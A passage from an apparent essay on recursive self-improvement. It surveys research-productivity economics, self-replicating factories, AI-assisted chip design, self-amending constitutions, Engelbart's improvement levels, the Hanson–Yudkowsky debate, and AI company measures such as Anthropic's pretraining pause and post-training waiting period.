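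- **β** (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, researchers who know twice as much also discover twice as much each year. If β is 0.5, they discover about 1.4 times as much. If β is 1, the help they get from existing knowledge exactly offsets the loss of easy discoveries, and they add the same amount every year. Above 1, they add less and less.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, L^λ / A^β. This rate stays steady only if the numerator rises as fast as the denominator, so each 1% increase in knowledge requires about (β/λ)% more researchers.

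Suppose that β is 1 and that 1,000 researchers add 5 units a year to a stock of 100, so knowledge grows by 5% a year. When the stock reaches 200, the same researchers still add 5 units a year, but knowledge grows by only 2.5%.

| Stock of knowledge | Growth with 1,000 researchers | Researchers needed for 5% growth if λ = 1 | Researchers needed for 5% growth if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
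| 200 | 2.5% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 400 | 1.25% | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 800 | 0.6% | 8,000 | 64,000 |

At 5% growth the stock doubles about every 14 years, so even with λ at 1 the field has to double its staff that often. It can do this for a while by hiring people from other fields, but in the long run the number of researchers can't keep growing faster than the population. If hiring stops, the original 1,000 researchers still add 5 units a year, but that is a shrinking percentage of what people already know.

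Jones was responding to an influential 1990 model by Paul Romer, in which β is in effect 0 and a constant number of researchers can keep growth steady forever. In Romer's model, more researchers also produce faster growth. But the number of American researchers had risen substantially, and the economy was still growing at about the same rate.

### Chips, crops and medicine

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked for the same pattern in particular industries. It defined research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of progress, such as crop yields, divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so money spent on equipment counts as if it had paid for more researchers.

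Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This pace held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers to sustain, which means research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* recounts that yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

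The results for medicine were more varied. According to an MIT Sloan summary, research productivity measured by new drugs that American regulators approved fell by 3.5% a year, which would halve it in about 20 years. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life that research saved with the number of studies published. Productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 if they counted all studies and 4.8 if they counted only clinical trials, although it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s. This rise and fall fits a pattern Sunehag describes, in which a new method develops slowly, then brings rapid progress, then yields less and less until another method comes along.

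Chips are the mildest case by the standards of the Jones model, even though their 18-fold increase in research effort makes them look like one of the worst. Transistor counts doubled more than 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. Crop yields didn't double even once. At the rates Bloom and colleagues found, doubling them would require roughly eight to 40 times as much research effort. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2 for chips and between 3 and 5 for crops. Which of these an improvement loop resembles matters a great deal, since a 14% increase in research effort per doubling is much easier to supply than an eightfold one.

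### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and colleagues compare this year's growth with this year's research, although a new crop variety can take decades to develop and spread. They also object to the assumption that knowledge lasts forever. Pests evolve to overcome resistant crops, so farmers need new research just to stop yields from falling.

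Studies of industrial research often assume that knowledge loses 15% of its value each year. If the stock of knowledge is 100 units, researchers must add 15 units a year to keep it level. If they double their effort and add 30, the stock rises towards 200 and then levels off. Steady growth therefore requires more and more research, even if each researcher remains equally productive.

This changes the explanation more than the result. Alston and Pardey agree that growth per unit of research has fallen. They estimate that it fell by a factor of 38 in the American economy between 1935 and 2005, close to the factor of 42 that Bloom and colleagues report. They would have objected much less to a paper on whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, and Bloom and colleagues concede that this question might have been a more accurate title.

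Fort and colleagues question whether growth is a good measure of new ideas. If researchers breed a better seed and farmers don't buy it, yields stay flat and the research looks unproductive. Fort and colleagues therefore used patents to measure ideas directly, for all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose. When a firm spent 10% more on research, it got about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more towards the end. Asterisk reports that the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled per dollar of research. Growth from other sources declined, which Asterisk attributes to markets in which the most productive firms no longer win customers from the rest.

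Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are only some of the ideas that matter. Even a constant number of ideas per researcher would not restore Romer's steady growth. In the table's example, if λ is 1, each researcher produces the same amount every year, but steady growth still requires a growing number of researchers. A fixed number could sustain steady growth only if each researcher's yearly output of ideas grew in proportion to the stock of existing knowledge.

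*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing, finds that research has become better at producing useful ideas, but those ideas make rivals' technology obsolete faster. It concedes that researchers have "fished out" some narrow areas, such as chip density.

That exception matters for AI because algorithmic efficiency, like the number of transistors on a chip, is a narrow target. Unsold seeds and weak competition could explain slow growth across an economy, but they can't easily explain why engineers need more effort than before to double the number of transistors. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' growing knowledge would not be enough to keep progress in AI algorithms accelerating without another feedback loop.

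### How researchers decide what to keep

A mathematical idea has to be proved, and anyone with enough training can check each step of the proof against agreed rules. A computer can also check it if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that such checks cost almost nothing, so programs can generate and score huge numbers of possible solutions. Programs have used this method to improve on the best known answers to some problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

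Replication is the nearest thing experimental science has to checking a proof. Another team repeats an experiment to see whether it gets the same result. This can reveal that a result came from chance or a mistake, but it may take as much time and money as the original experiment. Peer review, in which a journal asks a few experts to judge a paper before publishing it, takes less of both. The experts rarely repeat the work, so a paper can pass peer review and still be wrong.

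The slowest test of an idea is whether other researchers use it, which can take decades to become clear. It is also the most important test for recursion in knowledge, because a correct finding that nobody uses makes no later discovery easier. AI developers can often test a new version within hours and build on it the same day, although its score can be misleading in ways that years of use would expose.

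All of these tests except computer-checked proof depend on experts' time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers, and says that sustaining peer review will require new approaches.

### A theorem and a model

A new theorem changes what mathematicians know, but it doesn't make them think faster or increase their number. A better AI model can do research itself, and a company can run as many copies as its chips allow.

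Asterisk illustrates Romer's theory of growth with a car factory. A company that opens a second factory needs more workers and machines, but it can reuse the blueprints. Ideas are easy to copy, while raising and educating a new researcher takes more than 20 years. An AI model's weights are a file, so a company can copy them as easily as a blueprint, and each copy can do some of a researcher's work. In the Jones model, a theorem adds only to the stock of knowledge (A), while a better AI model can also act like an increase in research labor (L).

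The difference is one of degree, though. A student who has learned calculus can solve problems that the best ancient mathematicians could not, so in practice knowledge does make people better researchers. But each student has to learn it from scratch, and each generation has more to learn. Copies of a model start with everything the original learned in training. They also share its blind spots, so a thousand copies may find much less than a thousand different people would.

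OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof gave mathematics an important new theorem but did not in itself improve any model. Sunehag reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens to produce the proof, or roughly 13 million tokens per agent.

It is less clear how much the proof improved mathematicians. Days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that people work on such problems mainly to develop understanding. He concluded that a solution would add almost no value to mathematics if an autonomous AI system produced it with enormous computing power and the process stayed hidden from the public. Sunehag judges a proof by whether it gives readers ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems, however much computation went into it.

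By that test, the early signs are good. The researchers who proved a further result the next day had a language model inspect the Lean version of the proof, and another study made part of the construction easier to understand. Both depended on OpenAI releasing the proof. Tao's objection is stronger for results that companies keep to themselves or that nobody manages to explain. AI agents might still build on a formal proof that no person understood, in which case mathematics would keep growing but people would learn little from it.

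### More hypotheses than experiments

Outside mathematics, AI's effect on knowledge depends more on whether anyone can test its ideas. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) also reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

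Discovery can speed up even as the backlog grows. A laboratory might once have had ten ideas a year and tested all of them. If AI helps it to have 20 ideas and test 12, its backlog grows by eight a year, but it gets 20% more results. It may do even better if it picks the most promising 12. However, the survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, and about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

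Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI's output. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five hours. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. Almost all of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

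How much it does so will probably depend on how each field runs its experiments. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that computational fields can go from hypothesis to tested result without leaving the computer. Elsewhere, checking a prediction often means doing a physical experiment. Robots can do some of these, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are mostly chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. AI research is one of the computational fields, but its experiments need chips, so AI researchers can also end up with more ideas than they can test.

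## Machines that make machines

AI researchers need more chips to test more ideas. Machines make those chips, and other machines made those machines. This loop takes two forms. In replication, a factory helps build another factory like itself, so output rises with the number of factories. In improvement, machines help make better machines, which can then make parts that nobody could make before.

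### Copies that make copies

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of replication in the 1940s. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), a study of whether a factory on the Moon could copy itself, describes von Neumann's two main models. In the first, a machine moves around in a "sea" of spare parts, following instructions on a tape:

1. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape calls for, and throws it back if not.
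2. It joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine with a blank tape.
3. It copies its own tape onto the blank one.
4. It switches on the second machine, which starts again at step 1.

The third step answers the old objection that a machine building from a description of itself would need a description that includes the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's tape only has to describe the rest of the machine, because the machine copies the tape without interpreting it. Living cells use DNA in much the same two ways, following it as instructions and copying it.

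Von Neumann described this machine only informally. For a rigorous proof, he used a grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. A pattern on this grid can build a copy of itself. Neither model covers improvement, and NASA notes that von Neumann largely did not address whether successive generations of machines could improve. Each copy takes as long as its parent did to make the next one, so production speeds up only because more copies are working.

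### Better tools from worse ones

Machine tools, such as lathes, cut metal into parts for other machines. If a lathe wobbles, the parts it cuts will be slightly uneven, and a new lathe made from those parts might wobble even more. It isn't obvious how anyone could use a lathe to make a more accurate one.

Engineers solved this problem with better tests. In 1840 the English engineer Joseph Whitworth described a way to make flat metal plates without a flat plate to compare them with. A worker coats one plate with dye, rubs another against it and scrapes down the high spots that the dye marks. Two plates are not enough, because a slight dome fits into a slight hollow. The worker therefore uses three plates and scrapes them until every pair fits. If the first plate were domed, the second and third would both have to be hollow to fit it, and two hollow plates don't fit each other. All three pairs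 fit only when all the plates are flat, provided the worker also turns the plates to rule out matching twists.

A flat plate then helps engineers make straighter guides for a lathe, and that lathe cuts more accurate parts for the next one. The tools can improve because the test reveals errors smaller than the ones the tools leave.

### Closure

Von Neumann's machine is given its parts, but a real factory has to make or buy them. A productive system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* defines full closure as the ability to make all of those parts and every tool needed to make them.

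The list of parts a factory must make to copy itself can be finite, even though it includes the parts of the machines that make other parts. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and the machines that make them add another 500 kinds. If each further round of machines adds half as many new kinds as the last, the list stops at about 2,000. If every round added as many new kinds as the one before, the list would never end and the factory could never copy itself.

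NASA cites studies of manufacturing in space that estimate 90–96% closure is achievable. The rest, which engineers call "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Even a small imported share can limit growth severely. NASA imagined a 100-ton factory that spends a year setting up and then builds one copy of itself a year, as does every copy. With full closure, there would be 512 factories after ten years. Now suppose that Earth can send only 40 tons of parts a year:

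| Closure | Imports for each new factory | Most new factories a year | Factories after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | No limit from imports | 512 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 40 | 184 |
| 96% | 4 tons | 10 | 66 |
| 90% | 10 tons | 4 | 32 |

At 96% closure, the number of factories doubles each year until there are 16, and then grows by ten a year. The number can keep doubling only if imports double too. Higher closure postpones the slowdown, but as long as the factories need any imports, their number will eventually grow only as fast as the supply of imports allows.

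The last few per cent also take the most raw material to make locally. NASA calculated that a lunar factory could obtain more than 90% of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Obtaining all of them would take 45 kilograms for a design that used 18 chemical elements and 2,984 for one that used 84. NASA concluded that importing the last 5–10% might be cheaper.

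In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) accept that advice only for the early years. They calculate that if lunar industry grew exponentially, even tiny computer chips would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. Under their plan, rockets would deliver as little as 12 tonnes of advanced equipment, which would build cruder machines from local materials. Each later generation would build something more advanced, until the Moon had its own chip factories. The industry might never copy itself exactly, because it would always be building something better.

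Exponential growth would still run out of room. NASA estimated that about three billion of its factories would cover the Moon. If the number of factories doubled every year, they would reach that total in about 33 years.

### Three loops in AI hardware and software

AI developers also import their vitamin parts. They write their own software, but most buy chips that other companies design and make. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers what would happen if AI took over more of this supply chain. It describes three loops and estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each could add to effective compute before reaching physical limits.

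| Loop | What AI would do | Main delays | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, data and other methods | About three months to train a leading model, less for changes after training | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and chipmaking equipment | Months to adapt factories, and many months to produce a large stock of new chips | About 6 |
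| Chip production | Use robots to build and run chip factories, and to mine and transport the materials | Years to build new factories | About 5 using energy captured on Earth, and another 9 using all of the Sun's energy |

These limits are very uncertain. For software, Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI as capable as top human experts will take 10²⁹ calculations to train, compared with about 10²⁴ for a person's learning. Matching human efficiency would be an improvement of five orders of magnitude, and they guess that another seven might be possible. That makes 12, though they give 13 in their summary, a small difference given the uncertainty. If the first such AI took only 10²⁷ calculations, the same method would give a total of ten.

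They expect the current approach to making chips to yield about two orders of magnitude of improvement. The other four would require getting close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase one bit of information.

The estimates also don't specify how long the growth would take. Davidson and colleagues use Nvidia's revenue as a rough guide and assume that the stock of AI chips doubles every 12 months. At that rate, the stock would take almost 17 years to grow by five orders of magnitude. By their figures, algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year, so improving by 12 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years. Either could happen much sooner if AI sped up its own loop.

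They expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last, since production needs robots as well as research. Yet they consider chip production the most likely of the three to accelerate by itself once it is fully automated, at about 80%, compared with 50% for software. Their reason is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as materials and energy last, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. In software, twice as much research may produce less than twice as much improvement.

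### AI in chip design

AI has made a more visible start on chip technology than on the other hardware loop. To design a chip, engineers describe its circuits in a specialised programming language, test the description in simulation and turn it into a detailed layout. They then send the layout to a factory, a step called tape-out.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an AI agent took a simple processor from a 219-word specification through every step up to tape-out in 12 hours. The result was a layout, not a physical chip. The processor would run at 1.48 GHz, a little below the specified 1.6 GHz, and perform about as well as a cheap Intel processor from 2011.

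Much of the agent's work was checking its design. It ran programs on the design and compared every result with that of a standard simulator. In one case, after a jump to another part of the program, the design carried out instructions it should have skipped, and the agent traced the fault to its cause. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a later version of the agent that took 80 hours to build an accelerator, a chip specialised for AI calculations.

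A leading commercial chip is a much bigger job. According to Krishna and colleagues, it costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken a chip called Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's models. Jalapeño is for inference, which means running trained models.

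The nine months began with the first circuit code, but the original concept dates from late 2024, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hires to tape-out, which they still call extremely fast.

In November, OpenAI published details of the models' contribution. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* that the models' changes shrank one of Jalapeño's two main calculating units by about 13% and the other by about 10%. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less space and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Engineers confirmed the improvements on the finished chip.

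OpenAI's models also worked for AMD on parts of a leading graphics chip that engineers had already optimised heavily. They improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. That is the best result for any one part, so the whole chip probably improved by less. OpenAI says the work took less than five months and would normally take about a year. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture.

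AI's contribution to Jalapeño's overall performance is less clear. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as leading commercial systems. Making the calculating units 10–13% smaller leaves room for more of them, but that can't explain most of the gain. OpenAI attributes the gain to designing the chip, memory, network and software together so that less data has to move.

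Jalapeño could still become part of a loop. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that the chip is not designed for training, but AI agents need inference to write code and run experiments. By June, test samples in the lab were running one of OpenAI's coding models. If models running on Jalapeño help design its successor, the chip will have helped produce a better one, though that alone would not show recursive gain.

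### When a new chip is worth making

Checking that a chip design will work often accounts for more than half of the cost of development, according to Krishna and colleagues. A software company can correct a bad change within minutes, but a mistake in a chip may require another tape-out, which can cost tens of millions of dollars.

Next, the factory has to produce enough good copies. It makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and the share of chips that work is called the yield. Suppose a wafer costs $18,000 and holds 60 chips. With a 90% yield, each working chip costs about $333 to make. With a 30% yield, it costs $1,000, even though the design is the same. Simulating the circuit isn't enough to predict the yield, because the yield also depends on dust, chemicals and the accuracy of the factory's machines.

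Sales of the chip also have to cover its development cost. A development cost of $400 million adds $100 per chip if four million are sold, but $100,000 per chip if only 4,000 are sold. A company might therefore reject an excellent design because too few customers want it. AI could make more specialised chips worthwhile by making design cheaper, though each chip would still need time in a factory.

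### Construction and energy

Faster design shortens only part of the process. Jalapeño's designers began work in mid-2024 and reached tape-out in late 2025. OpenAI planned to start installing the chips by the end of 2026, roughly 30 months after work began, and in August it was still checking that they were ready for mass production. If the nine months from the first circuit code to tape-out had taken no time, the project would still have taken about 21 months. Krishna and colleagues likewise argue that their agent has to handle every stage of design, because any stage left to people would hold up the rest.

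New factories take longer still. If building one takes three years, a company could train 12 models in succession, at three months each, before the factory made its first chip. AI might help plan the building and operate the machines, but concrete has to set and suppliers have to make the equipment. Davidson and colleagues expect these delays to shrink as AI and robots improve. They also expect new technology to make up for scarce raw materials, as it usually has.

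Finished chips need electricity. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, so a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run at most 1.4 million of them. The real number would be lower because cooling, memory and networks need power too. A developer with more chips than its grid connection can supply has to leave some switched off until someone builds more power lines or generators. Chips that do 1.5 times as much work per watt have the same effect as a grid connection 1.5 times as large, but a further gain requires another generation of chips.

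### Copying a program and copying a factory

A data centre can copy a model's weights in seconds or minutes at almost no cost. Building a second chip factory takes years and billions of dollars, and even with identical plans, engineers have to adjust its machines until enough of the chips work. A software improvement can therefore spread to every copy of a model almost at once, while chipmakers have to introduce an improved process one factory at a time.

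But each copy of a model needs chips from the factory to run. If it needs eight, a company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies. Better software might reduce the requirement to four chips and double the number of copies without any construction. To run still more copies, the company needs another software improvement or more chips. One of the main disputes about an intelligence explosion is how far software progress can continue without more chips.

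## Institutions that change how they change

Companies decide what their factories and models do, following rules that people can change. Some of those rules set out how to change the rules. A club's constitution, for example, usually includes a procedure for amending it. Institutional recursion begins when people use such a procedure to change the procedure itself.

### Rules about rules

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of such rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a community that had only primary rules, which tell people what to do, such as not to steal. Nobody there could settle an argument about what the rules were, the rules could change only as slowly as habits do, and nobody would have the authority to decide whether someone had broken one. A legal system solves these problems with secondary rules, which are rules about the primary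 ones:

- **Rules of recognition** identify which rules count as law.
- **Rules of change** specify who can make or repeal a law, and how.
- **Rules of adjudication** give courts the power to decide cases.

Rules of change often come in layers. A town council can change the parking rules, a parliament can change the council's powers, and a constitution limits what the parliament can do. The top layer has no rule above it, so either nobody can lawfully change it, or people have to change it by using it on itself.

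### Applying Article V to itself

In the United States, the top layer is Article V of the Constitution. Its text, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Article V* reprints, sets out two steps:

1. **Proposal.** Two thirds of both houses of Congress propose an amendment. Alternatively, the legislatures of two thirds of the states (34 of 50) can require Congress to call a convention that proposes amendments.
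2. **Ratification.** Three quarters of the states (38 of 50) approve the amendment, through their legislatures or through special conventions, whichever Congress chooses.

Thirteen states can therefore block any amendment, however few people live in them.

First Things' *The Paradox of Constitutional Amendment* considers whether the states could raise the three-quarters requirement for ratifying an amendment to 90%. If Congress proposed this and 38 states ratified it, every later amendment would need 45 states, so those 38 could not reverse the change on their own. Lowering the requirement to two thirds would also take 38 states, but after that 34 could ratify any amendment, including one that lowered it further. By Sunehag's test this looks like a recursive gain, because the next change takes less work, though it would not make the next amendment any better.

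The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that a rule can't lawfully amend itself in this way, because the change involves a contradiction. The philosopher Peter Suber sets out the argument in a chapter of his book on the subject (*Self-Application*). With the 90% example, it goes like this:

1. An amendment becomes law if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three quarters of the states have ratified a new version of Article V.
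3. Therefore the new version is law, and an amendment becomes law if and only if 90% of the states ratify it.

The third statement contradicts the first, and consistent premises can't imply a conclusion that contradicts one of them. One could object that the old and new rules are never in force at the same time, but Ross would answer that the new rule still gets its authority from the old one, so the old one has to be among the premises.

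Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts the contradiction but denies that it makes the change unlawful. By 1990, 47 of the 50 states had changed the amendment clauses of their own constitutions, and no court had struck down any of the changes. Nobody has formally amended Article V. Suber argues that a change becomes law because the people and officials accept it as law, whether or not a logician would. Ross's view also implies that no new country could ever have a lawful government, because if every valid rule needed an earlier, higher rule to authorise it, the chain would have to go back forever.

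The contradiction may come from treating an amendment as a deduction. A computer program can replace its own update routine without contradiction, running the old routine once and the new one from then on. Suber considers several attempts to remove the contradiction and finds that they all fail, but his main conclusion doesn't depend on their failure, because if acceptance makes an amendment law, it does so whether or not there is a contradiction.

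Acceptance also limits how far people can protect a rule from change. Article V ends by protecting two other parts of the Constitution from amendment. As the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* explains, the first protection barred all amendments from banning the importation of slaves before 1808. The second has no end date and prevents any state from losing its equal vote in the Senate unless it consents.

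The Senate shield protects the states' equal votes but, as Suber notes in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, does not expressly protect itself. Thirty-eight states might therefore delete the shield with one amendment and take away another state's senators with a second. Most commentators think the shield implicitly covers itself, and Suber finds this reasonable, since there would be little point in a protection that people could remove first.

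Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A continuing power can do anything at any time except permanently limit itself. A self-embracing power can also permanently limit itself, but afterwards it is no longer unlimited. The Gödel machine's power over its own code is self-embracing, because it can permanently delete its proof searcher. Suber thinks constitutions are different, since a later generation can always refuse to accept that an earlier one has bound it.

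### Engelbart's three levels

Hart's rules of change determine who can make a change, but they don't help anyone to make a good one. Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, was interested in how organisations get better at improving. He divided their work into three levels:

- **A: doing the work.** A hospital treats patients.
- **B: improving the work.** The hospital introduces electronic records.
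- **C: improving how it improves.** The hospital starts to try out each new idea on one ward before the others adopt it.

Suppose the hospital used to try four ideas a year, and one helped. If small trials let it try 12 ideas a year and a quarter of them still help, it makes three useful changes a year. This one improvement at level C has tripled the pace of improvement at level A, but the pace then stays the same. To keep speeding up, the hospital would have to keep finding better ways to improve, and the methods it had already found would have to help it find more.

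Engelbart thought that organisations neglected level C. He suggested that even competitors could share the work, because a good way to run a trial is useful to almost everyone. He also applied the idea to his own laboratory in California, which built a computer system for writing and sharing documents and used it to develop the next version. By its public demonstration in 1968, the system had a mouse, screens that people in different places could share, and links between documents.

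In most of the experiments on self-improving AI, people wrote the procedure at level C and the system could not change it. Hyperagents are an exception.

### Deciding whether a change is better

The easiest test of a change to an institution is whether it is valid under the existing rules. For an amendment to the US Constitution, that includes counting whether 38 states have ratified it. But validity doesn't show whether the change is good. The amendment that banned alcohol met every requirement of Article V in 1919, and the country repealed it 14 years later.

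Consent is a second test of a new rule. Even a valid rule does little if most people ignore it, and on Suber's account enough acceptance can make a rule law even when its logic is faulty. Consent is harder to measure than validity, because people may put up with a rule they dislike or agree to one they haven't understood.

The third test is survival in competition. A badly organised company loses customers, and its rivals copy whatever seems to work elsewhere. But a company can also survive because it is lucky, has no serious competitors, or leaves other people to pay for the damage it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that commercial competition can push AI companies to lower their standards, but argues that it can also raise them. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he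 asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

If two programs give the same answers and one takes eight hours instead of ten, almost everyone would choose the faster one. But people could agree on every effect of a 90% rule for amending the Constitution and still disagree about whether to adopt it. More testing would not settle the argument, because some people want to keep the Constitution as it is and others want to change it.

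Institutional changes are also harder to test. A developer can run two versions of a program on the same data, but no one can run the United States under two versions of Article V at once and compare the results. Some reforms also change who judges them, as when a country gives women the vote and roughly doubles the electorate that can later keep or reverse that decision.

AI developers have some of these problems too. They can measure whether a model writes faster code, but whether it refuses too many requests depends on what people want from it.

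The main limit on institutional recursion is a lack of agreement. In 1971 the US states took about 100 days to ratify an amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. Another amendment, on congressional pay, went to the states in 1789 and came into force in 1992. Both went through the same procedure and needed the same share of the states, so the procedure can't explain the 202-year difference.

Even when people agree on a change, it takes time for officials to write regulations, staff to learn them and courts to hear the first cases. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that when AI does 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can determine how fast the whole process goes, and gives bureaucracy as one example. It adds that slow and contested change in institutions is often useful. A slow procedure gives people who would lose from a bad change time to notice it and object.

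People are more willing to accept losing a vote if they trust the winners to follow the rules and hold another vote later. Without that trust, they demand a veto over future changes, which makes the institution slower and harder to improve.

### Firms and economies already improve themselves

Companies reinvest their profits, reorganise and use their own products, and whole economies have become better at growing. The economist Robin Hanson has estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. In a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that tools that help make better tools are not unusual. In the past, the gains have spread through trade and imitation, and nobody has used such tools to get far ahead of everyone else. Some people go further and conclude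 that AI adds nothing new in kind.

Hanson's test case was Engelbart's laboratory. It had tools for improving its own tools years before almost anyone else, and a clear idea of why that might matter. The laboratory did not take over the computer industry, let alone the world. Companies adopted the mouse and its other inventions, and they and their customers got most of the benefit.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. The mouse and the document system made some of the engineers' work easier but did not make the engineers cleverer. If an engineer spends a fifth of the day writing and finding documents, software that cuts that time to zero raises output by only a quarter. The next version can't repeat that gain, because the engineer spends the rest of the day thinking.

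The same problem affects every organisation made of people. A company with one brilliant chip designer can give that person assistants and write down the methods that work, but it can't have a thousand such designers by next week or make the one it has twice as clever. A restaurant chain can open a new branch with the same recipes and training manual, but it can't copy the judgement of the person who developed the recipes. An AI company, however, can copy the system that does the work, and when it trains a better one, every copy can be better.

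This reply gives a reason to expect the AI loop to be much stronger than earlier ones, but it does not refute Hanson's point that self-improvement is old. Hanson's own work supports that reason. He expects that an economy in which computers run copies of human minds could double in weeks or months. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore agree that being able to copy skilled workers would matter enormously. They disagree mainly about whether one system or company could pull far ahead of the rest.

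For now, an AI company can copy only some of its workers, because it depends on people to choose the problems and judge the results. If the "self" that improves is the whole company, Hanson's comparison with ordinary firms still fits the part that relies on people quite well.

### Rules for the AI loop

Institutions also decide which changes remain in the AI self-improvement loop. A company or government can require a test before a developer trains a model, before staff use it for research, or before the public can use it.

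A test before public release has the least direct effect on the loop, because a model that fails can still write code and run experiments for its successor inside the company. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has paused model launches as a safety measure. Pausing a launch can protect the public from misuse and cost the company revenue, but it doesn't stop this internal use.

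Outside evaluators can examine what a company does before it releases a model. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and he wants a law requiring every leading AI company to do the same. But evaluators only report what they find, and somebody else has to act on it, so Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, internal training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a clear procedure that avoids arbitrary decisions.

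In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this power but doubts that any procedure could avoid contested judgements. He thinks the science of risk assessment is not yet good enough. Officials have no way to measure the risk from a model that is comparable to counting the states that have ratified an amendment.

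In November 2026, Anthropic announced two decisions that affect its own loop more directly. The first was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require better security and alignment (how reliably a model pursues the intended goals) than it then had. Anthropic thus raised its acceptance criterion and found that it did not yet meet the new standard. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

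The second decision was a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This delays the point at which a new model starts to help build the next one. Anthropic calls it an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for all the leading companies.

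The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of how AI research might speed up. Gould and Bostock (2026) used it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how long these measures would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

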